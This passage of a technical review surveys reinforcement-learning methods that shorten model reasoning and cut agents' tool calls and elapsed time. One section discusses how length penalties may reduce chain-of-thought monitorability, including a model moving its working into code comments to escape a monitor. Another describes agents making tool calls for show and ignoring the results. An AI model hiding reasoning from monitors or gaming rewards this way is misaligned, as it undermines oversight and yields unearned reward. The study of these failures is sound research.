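Part of the growth in length came from the training algorithm. In its original form, GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token receives a push of −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only −0.0001 in a 10,000-token one. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, the model drifts towards them. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones, but that doesn't help with the problems the model gets wrong.

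Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length, so it penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, whatever the answer's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. Lamb and colleagues trained all their agents with this variant because the two divisions can make failed attempts longer. The loss in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a large open model from Moonshot, divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which also gives tokens in long and short answers the same weight.

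Training can also become biased towards short answers when it begins before every attempt has finished, because short attempts finish first. Many developers train this way to save time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that short attempts dominated the early batches. Its developers sometimes discarded the first short samples to return, and limited how many attempts from each dataset could run at once. A team that sees answers get shorter during such training could easily attribute the change to its token penalty when it was caused by the order in which attempts finished.

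### How much can training remove?

*DLER* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, returned to truncation, the crudest penalty. Earlier attempts had lost accuracy, and others had responded with more elaborate formulas. The DLER researchers argued that the optimisation method caused the loss. When truncation turns many rewards to zero, a few attempts at a problem give a poor estimate of the average reward and its spread, so they normalised rewards over the whole batch. The model also settled too early on a narrow range of phrasings, so they loosened the limit on how far training may raise the probability of an unlikely token. They also filtered out problems on which every attempt scored the same. With these changes, they cut output by more than 70% and reported higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening answers.

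*LACONIC* (2026) sets a target length and adjusts the penalty on tokens during training to reach it. The penalty acts much like the multiplier in a constrained Markov decision process. *LACONIC* reports that mathematics answers became less than half as long, while accuracy held or improved. On general knowledge and multilingual questions, which were not part of the training, the model used 44% fewer tokens.

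These percentages depend as much on the starting model as on the method. DLER's figures come from small models that had learned to reason by imitating a much larger and very wordy one, so there was a lot to remove.

### Toggle

*Kimi K2.5* reports a smaller saving in a model with about a trillion parameters. It also describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use a larger allowance later. Even on hard problems, they fell back on the shortened reasoning they had learned in training, so a customer who paid for more thinking would get little benefit.

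Toggle, the team's remedy, switches between two training phases every few iterations. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer scores zero if it exceeds the problem's token budget, but only if the model already solves that problem often enough. In the other phase, length doesn't affect the score, up to the maximum the software allows.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a problem has a budget of 8,000 tokens. The model attempts it eight times and succeeds six times, but two of those successes use more than 8,000 tokens. In the budgeted phase, those two receive no reward. If the model instead succeeds only twice, after 15,000 and 20,000 tokens, both successes keep their full reward because 25% is below the threshold. The model can therefore learn to solve a problem before it has to solve it within the budget. Toggle sets the budget once, before training starts, from a chosen percentile of the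 lengths of correct answers. The budget therefore doesn't tighten as answers get shorter, as the standard in the k1.5 reward did.

Toggle reduced output tokens by 25 to 30% on average when tested on K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi model, with what the developers call a negligible effect on performance. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to science and general-knowledge questions, with a marginal loss of accuracy.

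The finished K2.5 used fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of the seven reasoning benchmarks with published token counts for both models. On the 2025 AIME, K2.5 averaged 25,000 tokens and scored 96.1%, while K2 Thinking averaged 30,000 and scored 94.5%. The exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which K2.5 used slightly more. The two models differ in much besides Toggle, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on the same AIME with 15,000 tokens, which shows how much room remained to reduce token use.

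The evidence that Toggle saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it prevents length-overfitting. The developers report observing length-overfitting but give no figures for it. Equal accuracy at shorter lengths doesn't test whether Toggle prevents it. Testing that would require training one model with Toggle and another with a constant budget, then giving both far more tokens than either was allowed in the budgeted phase and seeing which improves.

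### Effort levels in current models

Effort control in DeepSeek's models has changed within a year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had the separate modes Non-Think, High and Max. Its successor has an effort setting from 1 to 100, which the software writes into the instructions that precede the task.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* confirms the linear cost that Lamb and colleagues attribute to it, with two qualifications. The penalty counts only reasoning tokens, and it measures them against a fixed reference length. The user never states a budget, and the model has no limit to respect. What the effort setting changes is the price. For effort b, the price per unit of reasoning is

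k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ),

where b_min is the lowest effort used in training and τ determines how fast the price falls. With τ at 25, a model asked for effort 100 would pay about 5% of the price at effort 25. During training the model attempts each task at several levels, and the algorithm compares only attempts made at the same level. Otherwise a low-effort attempt would look worse than a high-effort one of the same length merely because it had paid more.

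The exponential has a reason behind it. Suppose that further reasoning brings diminishing returns, so that the gain in the chance of success from one more token after ℓ tokens is a × e^(−ℓ/s). The model does best to stop when that gain has fallen to the price of a token. Writing L for the reference length, this happens where

a × e^(−ℓ/s) = k(b) / L.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ℓ = constant + (s/τ) × (b − b_min).

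If returns diminish exponentially with length and the penalty per token falls exponentially with effort, the best length grows linearly with effort. With s at 10,000 tokens and τ at 25, going from effort 50 to 75 adds 10,000 tokens, and so does going from 75 to 100. The developers call this a local approximation. It fails once the total penalty reaches its cap, because further tokens then add no penalty.

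Raising effort from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on each of eight reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex, very hard mathematics (one of the eight) | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE, agentic software engineering | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, agentic work on a command line | 82.4% | 90.6% |

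MathArena Apex alone accounts for more than half of the gain across the eight benchmarks, while accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.3 points. Low effort barely reduces accuracy on questions the model can already answer, but it reduces accuracy sharply on the hardest ones. It also saves few tokens per correct answer on those hard problems. At effort 25, the model wrote 29,100 tokens per Apex problem and solved a quarter of them, so it used about 115,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with about 131,000 at effort 100.

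For agents, the last step on the effort scale, to 100, made runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improved results only marginally. In DeepSeek's main results, accuracy rose steadily with effort on the two agentic benchmarks. When the developers repeated the tests with three different programs around the model, length still rose every time, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings in most cases. The setting therefore controls how much the agent writes more reliably than how well it performs.

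It also controls cost only partly, because these are counts of output tokens, and the agents that Ye and colleagues measured processed about 55 tokens for every one they wrote. If more effort means longer thought within the same number of turns, the total cost may rise by less than the output does. If it means more turns, the cost could rise by more, because the history is sent again each turn.

DeepSeek's public service offers three settings, low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100. "Low" is therefore the middle of the scale, well above the setting with the worst losses.

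Moonshot took another route with Kimi K3. Kimi (2026) announced at the model's launch in July that it would run at maximum effort, with low and high to follow, and NVIDIA's model page (2026) now lists all three. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot trained a separate expert for each level with step-function rewards and then distilled the experts into one model. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report, also describes separate experts. It counts nine, divided by domain and effort, followed by distillation from several teachers. Of these sources, only Lamb and colleagues report the step-function reward. They say K3 used Gate-Neg, the form that can reinforce failures within budget.

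Distillation can also lengthen an agent's reasoning, even when the teacher is more concise than the student. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text, the teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a four-billion-parameter agent learned from a teacher that used fewer tokens than it did, but its reasoning per turn became about twice as long. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two models' reasoning. The teacher has to judge reasoning unlike its own, and its corrections tend to prolong that reasoning. To fix this, *Muted Distillation* shows the teacher an empty block in place of the student's reasoning and trains only on what comes after.

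That experiment involved one small student, and the effect is not inevitable. DeepSeek also finishes its training with on-policy distillation, from more than 40 teachers, and its model still writes less at low effort. But because the effect can occur, a developer has to check the length of the distilled model's outputs as well as the experts'.

### Does shorter reasoning lose the checks?

Penalising tokens can remove useful ones along with redundant ones. The Kimi K2.5 report lists "repeated verifications" and mechanical calculations among the redundant patterns that Toggle reduced. Many second and third checks are surely redundant, but some are not, and average accuracy is a poor way to tell them apart. If a check uses 500 tokens and catches an error in one answer out of a hundred, removing it lowers accuracy by one percentage point. That would pass as negligible on most benchmarks, but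 someone using the model to reconcile accounts might well prefer to pay for the extra tokens.

DeepSeek's results give the objection some support. DeepSeek writes that effort governs how much an agent explores and verifies across turns, and both coding scores were about eight points lower at effort 25. But this compares settings of a single model that had been trained to do less at lower effort. It doesn't show how the model would have performed at full effort if it had been trained without a length penalty, or how much of the loss came from missing checks and how much from abandoned approaches. Toggle's comparison is more relevant because it is between K2 Thinking with and without the training, and accuracy held up. A still better test would be to plant errors in partly finished work and count how many each version catches.

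Developers increasingly rely on a monitor, either a person or a second model, to read an agent's reasoning for signs of misconduct. If a token penalty shortens that reasoning, the monitor may have less evidence. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though the smaller model used more computing power overall.

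This makes the worry plausible but doesn't show that length penalties reduce monitorability. The researchers varied how long models reasoned, but they did not train two otherwise identical models, one with a length penalty and one without. A model that writes little because a task is easy, or because the user asked for low effort, may differ from one trained to be terse. They also found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially reduce monitorability. When a new model is harder to monitor than the last, its developers will usually have changed many things at once, so attributing the difference to the length penalty would be a guess.

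A token penalty could make a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. If the model stops repeating the same calculation, the remaining text is easier to follow. But if it keeps the steps and compresses them into its own shorthand, the reasoning will be harder to monitor, even though the token count will look just as good.

Which tokens the developer counts also matters. DeepSeek's penalty counts only reasoning, which is the text a monitor reads, so a model can avoid the penalty by moving its working elsewhere, such as into comments in the code it writes. Lamb and colleagues prevent this by counting everything the agent writes in a turn. *The Assistance Dilemma* applies its separate allowances to each turn, so a short turn early on can't offset a long one later. These allowances help a developer who wants readable reasoning, because the tutor gains no reward for shortening reasoning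 that is already within its allowance.

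## What happens when tool calls are penalised?

Developers can penalise tool calls with the same formulas they use for tokens, but the result can be more drastic. A model under a token penalty still has to write an answer, whereas an agent under a tool-call penalty can stop making calls altogether and answer everything from memory. Where its memory is wrong, further reasoning won't supply the missing fact. The penalty therefore has to remove only the calls an agent doesn't need, but the number it needs varies from task to task and the designer doesn't know it in advance.

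### A standard taken from the model's own attempts

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, estimate that number from the model's own successes. Their method is OTC-PO, short for optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization. For each question it finds the correct attempt with the fewest calls. Write n for that number and m for the calls in the attempt being scored. A wrong answer scores 0. If n is at least 1, a correct answer scores

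sin(π × m / (m + n)),

which is 1 when m equals n, 0.87 when m is twice n, and 0.71 when it is three times n. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without a call, n is zero and a correct answer scores

cos(π × m / (2m + c)),

where c is the maximum number of calls allowed. With a maximum of four, no calls score 1, one call scores 0.87 and four calls score 0.50. Wang and colleagues multiply correctness by efficiency for a practical reason. When they added the two instead, the model earned more by calling less without getting the answer right.

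The standard moves as the model changes. Wang and colleagues carry n over from one pass through the training data to the next and update it whenever the model succeeds with fewer calls, so n can fall but never rise. Suppose that the model first solves a question with four calls, and that later attempts succeed with two, then one, then none. An attempt that still takes four calls and gives the right answer scores

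1.00, then 0.87, then 0.59, then 0.50.

The last step may be a lucky guess, and one such guess permanently sets n to zero for that question, even if the model would guess wrong nine times out of ten.

Wang and colleagues also built a version for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older training method. PPO doesn't compare attempts in groups, so this version has no n and always applies the cosine formula. The table compares both versions with the same training without an efficiency term. The models used a search tool for Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, and Python for the AIME problems.

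| Model and training | Test | Without OTC-PO | With OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9% correct, 3.28 calls | 44.6%, 1.04 calls |
| 7B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 39.9%, 1.70 calls | 44.4%, 0.99 calls |
| 3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3%, 1.74 calls | 35.5%, 1.01 calls |
| 7B mathematics model, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 2.1 calls | 36.7%, 0.7 calls |

The largest saving on search, 68.3%, is in the first row, so it comes from the version that doesn't use n. Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, which is a small flaw in the comparison. The change probably mattered little, because the same kind of instruction left the behaviour of untrained models almost unchanged in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026).

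Wang and colleagues want the model to learn how many calls each question needs. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO seems to have learned something like this. It averaged about one search on three collections of mostly single-fact questions, and nearly two on three of the four collections whose questions combine several facts. The 3-billion-parameter model apparently learned to search once, whatever the question. It averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches on each of the seven collections, and its accuracy fell on six of them.

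Their preferred measure, tool productivity, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, so it would not reveal such a problem. The model in the first row of the table scores 0.43. A model that answered 20% of questions correctly and made one call per hundred questions would score 20.

Other researchers have reused the efficiency term. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables. Adding the term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim and halved response length, while accuracy rose by four to five points on two benchmarks. The model made only about one call per claim even without the term, so these results are weak evidence about long runs.

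### How the number of calls falls to zero

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO as a baseline for their own method and trained it on longer research tasks. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the average number of tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. The agent had in effect stopped using tools, an outcome called call-count collapse.

It can begin with easy questions. Suppose that the model attempts a question eight times and is right every time, four times from memory and four times after one search. With a maximum of four calls, OTC-PO gives the first four attempts 1 and the others 0.87. The average is 0.933 and the standard deviation 0.067, so the group-relative advantages are

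no search: +1; one search: −1.

Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, this small difference in efficiency counts as much as the difference between right and wrong answers in a group where half the attempts succeed. Training therefore strongly discourages searching on this question, even though every search led to a correct answer.

The model uses the same weights for easy and hard questions, so the habit of not searching spreads to the hard ones. When the model can't answer a question from memory, a correct answer with the fewest searches still earns a reward of 1, while a failure earns 0. Training reinforces that correct answer, but only if the model searches in at least one of the group's attempts at the question. If it searches in half of its attempts, a group of eight will almost always include a search. If it searches in 10% of attempts, 43% of groups contain no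 search, and if it searches in 1%, 92% contain none.

When none of the eight attempts in a group makes a search call, the group provides no evidence that a search would have helped. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the group has no effect on training. If some succeed from memory, training reinforces answering from memory. Ye and colleagues note more generally that once every attempt in a group uses the same number of calls, the penalty for calls no longer distinguishes them. The model can't easily recover, because it would have to make calls to learn that they are worth making.

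When Ye and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps instead of 500, OTC-PO again ended with no tool calls, and the success rate on the training tasks fell along with the number of calls. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not collapse. A larger model may be more prone to this collapse because it can answer more questions from memory, which sets n to zero more often, but Ye and colleagues don't test this. They also trained the largest model at a higher learning rate than the other two, so size may not be the cause.

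This evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who developed a competing method. The version that collapsed may differ from the original, because they describe n as the minimum within the current group, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the minimum across passes, which they found more stable. Ye and colleagues did train their own method with the same learning rate and number of steps, and it kept calling tools.

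### Penalising calls only where they are unnecessary

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. They don't test this directly, though very large penalties did lower accuracy in their experiments. They also note that models trained with tools available rarely attempt a question without them, so training provides little evidence about which questions the model could have answered alone.

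Their method collects that evidence deliberately. Of 16 attempts at each question, at least two must be made without tools. The prompt forbids them, and the software refuses any call the model tries to make. The reward then depends on d, the share of the 16 attempts that failed, as a measure of difficulty. An attempt with m calls has its ordinary reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−(m − n)),

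where n is again the fewest calls in a correct attempt. Suppose that one of the tool-free attempts succeeded, so that n is zero, and consider a correct attempt with two calls. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, d is 0.125 and the factor is 0.24. If only two succeeded, d is 0.875 and the factor is 0.89. Early in training the model fails at most questions, so the penalty starts out weak and grows as the model improves.

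Across nine benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of 7% to 10% for three models, with 18% to 25% fewer tool calls. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score rose from about 54 to 58. Besides the penalty, the method gives extra weight to some tokens according to the model's confidence in them. This step accounts for some of the gain, since removing it also lowered scores.

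The savings came from search questions, where the same model's calls per question fell from 2.87 to 2.08. In mathematics they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model still ran Python about once per problem on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, although the untrained model had solved 90.2% of them without tools and the formula penalises calls most on such problems. One possible reason is that what the model learned from the tool-free attempts, which used a prompt that banned tools, didn't carry over to the ordinary prompt.

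Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, had more success on such problems. They penalise only correct attempts, and only on questions where fewer than 80% of attempts fail. They call the flaw in the group calculation shown by the eight-attempt example "sign reversal", because a correct attempt gets a negative advantage for using more calls than the others. To fix this, they calculate separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, and use the size of the first to limit the size of the second before adding them.

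If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, for example, each correct one has a correctness advantage of +0.58. A correct attempt with many calls might have an efficiency advantage of −2. Fang and Sun limit the size of this penalty to 99% of the correctness advantage plus a small constant, which gives about −0.57, and then multiply it by 0.9. The total is +0.06, so training still reinforces the attempt slightly. When all 16 attempts are correct, the correctness advantage is zero and the limit shrinks to the small constant, so efficiency cannot dominate the update. In a test without this limit, training became unstable after about 1,100 steps. Calls on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 0.97 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. With the limit, the model made 0.70 calls and kept its accuracy.

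With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.83 calls per GSM8K problem to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME problems, it used 28% fewer calls and scored 37.1% instead of 33.8%. It also beat the ordinary GRPO model by 4.8 points on those problems when neither could use tools. The model had evidently learned to do more of the mathematics itself, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim that heavy tool use holds back a model's own reasoning. Reasoning can't replace searching for facts as easily, and when Fang and Sun trained a search agent in the same way, its calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95.

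Fang and Sun also report that AdaTIR is more than 3.6 times as productive as OTC-PO on the 2024 AIME problems. That figure is unreliable, because their agent was limited to one call per problem and the OTC-PO result they quote allowed three. The limit alone makes a large difference: the baseline without any efficiency term had a productivity of 10.6 with three calls allowed and 29.7 with one. Comparing each method with its own baseline is fairer. OTC-PO halved the number of calls and solved one problem fewer out of 30, while AdaTIR cut calls by 44% and solved two more. This comparison favours AdaTIR, but by only three problems.

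In *Act Wisely*, Yan and colleagues (2026) also separate accuracy from efficiency in training. Their agent, which works with images, first learns to solve its tasks and only then learns to rely less on tools. They report that tool calls fell by orders of magnitude and accuracy rose.

### A budget fixed before training

Every method that uses group comparisons scores an attempt partly against what the current model can do. CARE-PO, by Ye and colleagues, instead takes its standard from outside the model, using successful runs in a public dataset. For each task, a judge model reduces the recorded run to its essential steps. The number of those steps becomes the reference budget, and the facts they retrieved become a checklist of evidence. A second prompt then has the estimate checked on the assumption that it is too low. The budget stays fixed throughout training, so it doesn't tighten as the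 agent improves. If the judge sets the budget wrong, the pressure to save calls will be too strong or too weak, but fewer calls will still score higher than more.

The cost of a run, u, counts three things:

u = (calls + exact repeats) / reference budget + share of the evidence not found.

An exact repeat therefore counts twice, and missing half of the evidence costs as much as spending half a budget. The reward is

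value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))],

where the value of a correct answer is 1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that passes through zero, so the factor in brackets always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. It equals 1 when the cost is exactly one budget. A larger γ makes the curve steeper and each call more expensive.

The table shows the reward for correct answers to the same task under reference budgets of 3 and 10, with γ set to 1. The budget of 10 is for illustration, since training used budgets of 3, 4 and 5.

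| Correct answer after | Reward, budget 3 | Reward, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No calls, no evidence found | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 calls, all evidence found | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 6 calls, all evidence found | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| 6 calls, one of them an exact repeat | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| 6 calls, half the evidence found | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Six calls are wasteful if the task needs three but economical if it needs ten. The first row shows how the design counters collapse. Under OTC-PO, a correct answer from memory earns the highest possible reward, but under this design it earns no more than an answer that used the whole budget, and less than one that found all the evidence in two calls. A correct guess still earns more than a correct answer that ran over budget, so the design weakens the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it.

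The two methods differ in how much credit they give a correct answer when the agent found nothing to support it. For an arithmetic problem, Wang and colleagues' view seems right, because the user can check the reasoning. But someone who asks a research agent about a company's debts needs a source, so an answer from memory is worth less even if it happens to be correct.

A failed run can also receive a reward, based on the share of the evidence it found multiplied by a number below one third. Even after multiplication by the largest efficiency factor, 1.5, this reward stays below 0.5, the minimum for a success. A failure without calls finds no evidence and receives nothing. When every attempt in a group fails, training therefore favours those that made progress efficiently, rather than the one that gave up first.

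Ye and colleagues also add the recorded successful run to each group of eight attempts. Suppose the recorded run made ten calls on a task with a budget of four, so it scores 0.55. If the model's eight attempts all fail without calling a tool, they score 0, and the recorded run raises the group's average to 0.06. The eight attempts then have negative advantages, and training reinforces the run that used tools. Once a model has stopped calling tools, its own attempts no longer include such a run for comparison. In most groups, the recorded run is so long that it scores below average, and the software then sets its advantage to zero so that training doesn't suppress it.

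A tag in the prompt sets the effort level to low or high. Training penalises tool calls more heavily under the low tag and rewards unfinished work more under the high tag. The user can then choose the effort level without retraining the model.

### What the fixed budget achieved

None of the three model sizes collapsed. In the last fifth of training, between 0.3% and 2.2% of rollouts made no tool calls. Ye and colleagues compared the trained agents with the untrained models and with OTC-PO on GAIA, averaging results over three runs. They used a version of the 27-billion-parameter OTC-PO agent saved before it collapsed.

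| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% solved, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

At 9 billion parameters, the low setting used 59% fewer calls with no measurable loss, and the high setting solved more tasks with 46% fewer calls. The high setting made more calls than the low setting at every model size, but only the 9-billion-parameter model solved more tasks with them. The extra calls didn't help the 4-billion-parameter model, and the largest model did better on the low setting. As with DeepSeek's effort setting, the tag controls resource use more reliably than success.

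Most of the saving required training. When Ye and colleagues gave the untrained 9-billion-parameter model the low tag, it made only 1.25 fewer calls and its success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points. After training, more than half of the saving came from runs that had previously reached the limit of twenty calls. The share of runs reaching that limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. The agent also made fewer calls on questions it could already solve, with a 57.5% reduction on the 37 questions that it answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

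The model that judged the dropped calls classified 58% as repeats, 20% as adding nothing and 21% as necessary. Accuracy didn't fall measurably on GAIA, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy under both tags on all four benchmarks whose questions require combining two or more facts. On one of these, 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% on low and 70.4% on high. With OTC-PO, it fell to 70.6%. Most of these questions need only two facts, so an agent can cut few calls before it loses one of them, and at this size the model on low made less than a quarter as many calls as the untrained model.

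The result depended on model size. CARE-PO caused no significant loss at 4 or 27 billion parameters, while OTC-PO did badly at both. At 4 billion, OTC-PO's accuracy on HotpotQA, another of the four, fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as tool calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77. An agent can lose many useful calls without collapsing.

It is unclear which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse. When Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence, the agent made slightly more calls and was just as accurate. They didn't report a test that removed the recorded run, or one that used a moving budget and left everything else unchanged. They trained a single model family on only 300 question-answering tasks. For every training task, the method also requires an answer that software can check and a successful run, which a company is unlikely to have for work that no agent has yet done well.

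### Calls made for show and calls avoided

A reward can also encourage calls whose results the agent ignores. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. Developers often reward research agents for a correct answer and proper formatting, including well-formed tool calls. An agent that already knows the answer can run a search, ignore the result and collect both rewards. This is easier with search than with a calculation, where a wrong output usually shows up in the answer.

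Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools than it originally had. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages, so it was mostly reading snippets. To test whether the agent used what it read, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". The agent often carried on as if it had found the information. Ma and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern, but they give only one step as an example and don't report a rate.

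Their own agent has to state after each call whether the result was useful and which passages it relies on. To check this, the software replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text and measures how far the model's probability of calling the result useful falls. A fall from 90% to 20% earns a reward of 0.7 for this part, and no fall earns zero. Two further parts reward valid citations and an answer that the evidence supports, with the emphasis shifting to correctness as the model improves.

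The trained agent used its tools more evenly and answered more questions correctly, 78.0% compared with 67.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. When Ma and colleagues offered it an irrelevant extra tool, its score on a set of biomedical questions fell by 1.7 points, while DeepResearcher's fell by 7.1. However, the test of evidence measures only whether the declaration depends on the passages, so a model could learn to make honest declarations while still taking its answer from memory. The reward for supported answers makes this less likely but probably doesn't rule it out.

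Penalising tool calls discourages calls made for show, because leaving one out avoids the penalty without changing the answer. CARE-PO's penalty for missing evidence could in principle encourage such calls again, since it credits a fact that appears in any search result, whether or not the agent uses it. But the agent never sees the checklist, so it would have to find the right facts to earn the credit.

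Avoiding useful calls is the more likely failure under a penalty, and a falling call count can hide it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that when a prompt tells untrained models to make fewer calls, accuracy drops much more per saved call on hard tasks than on easy ones. Asking the models to reason before each decision helped some of them on easy tasks but made others much worse. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

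## How can elapsed time be priced?

The user of an agent waits while the model writes and while its tools run. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore define elapsed time as the sum of both over all turns:

elapsed time = Σ (generation time + tool time).

When a model answers without tools, a token penalty also penalises time. When an agent uses slow tools, a token penalty misses most of the elapsed time. Suppose an agent takes six turns and spends 10 seconds writing in each (500 tokens at 50 tokens a second). If every turn ends with a one-second search, the run takes 66 seconds, and writing half as much would save 30 of them. If every turn ends with a five-minute test suite, the run takes 31 minutes, and writing half as much still saves only 30 seconds. An agent that waits on slow tests should think for longer if doing so avoids even one test run.

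The speed of the tools can also change which model does best. Ma and colleagues had six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, play four text adventure games, and added a delay of 0, 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each tool call. With no delay and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models at the game Detective, because it could make more moves. With a delay of 50 seconds, all the models made about the same number of moves, and the largest did best in all four games.

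### Deadlines and prices

Ma and colleagues' training method, Timely-RL, gives the model a time limit and a timer that it can consult. For reasoning problems the reward is

late: 0; on time but wrong: 0.1; on time and correct: 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(π/2 × t/T),

where t is the time used and T is the limit. The last term grows with the time used. In one run that they print, the trained model had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem and answered correctly after 1.36 seconds. Under this formula that answer earns 0.76, while the same answer just before the deadline would earn 1. Timely-RL therefore treats time as an allowance to use up. That makes sense for a game in which more moves bring more points, but a user with a simple question would rather have the answer early, and the formula pays as much for padding as for useful thought.

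Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate recorded games and a million solutions that a larger model had written under time limits. Ma and colleagues then tested it with three quarters of the time that a baseline run had needed for each problem. The table shows the share of problems that each version finished on time.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
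| None of the below | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for correctness only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. Timely-RL added about two problems out of 30 on the AIME and nothing on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The third row may be the more useful result, because rewarding correctness alone undid most of what the model had learned about finishing on time. The fully trained model was also more accurate than the untrained one under the tight limit, scoring 33.3% compared with 26.7% on the AIME and 52% compared with 42% on MATH.

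The gains were much larger on tasks with tools, but they may have come as much from learning those tasks as from learning to manage time. The model's average score at the game Zork rose from 2.3 to 27.5, and the accuracy of the programs it wrote to classify leaves rose from 32.0% to 93.9%. All four test games were among the sixteen used in training, and the training reward for machine learning was accuracy on the test sets of the same four tasks used in the evaluation.

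*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) includes elapsed time in the training reward. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to solve problems by calling search engines, code interpreters and other language models, including expensive ones such as GPT-5. Each attempt is measured on whether the answer was correct, how much money it cost, how long it took and how often it used each tool. Each quantity is rescaled within the group of attempts, so that the cheapest attempt scores 1 for money and the most expensive 0, while the fastest scores 1 for time and the slowest 0. The reward is the sum of these scores, weighted by the user's preferences, or zero if the answer is wrong.

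Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, money 0.2 and time 0.8, and has no preference among tools.

| Attempt | Money | Time | Money score | Time score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, using a large model | 10 cents | 2 minutes | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Correct, using small models | 2 cents | 10 minutes | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Correct, using both | 6 cents | 6 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
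| Wrong | 4 cents | 4 minutes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A user who cared more about money could swap the last two weights, and the reward would then favour the small models. During training, a sentence in the prompt states the user's preference, so one model learns to serve both kinds of user.

On two sets of hard questions, Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES, the trained model averaged 9.2 cents and 8.2 minutes per question. The same base model, prompted to use the same tools without this training, averaged 27.6 cents and 18.3 minutes and was less accurate on both sets. GPT-5 with search and code tools averaged 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes, and scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam compared with the trained model's 37.1%. Cost and time both fell, probably because calls to large models use both, so these averages don't show how much the charge for time contributed. When Su and colleagues gave the trained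 model a different set of models to call, none of which it had used before, its average time stayed at 8.2 minutes but its cost rose to 34.8 cents.

### Identical work, different times

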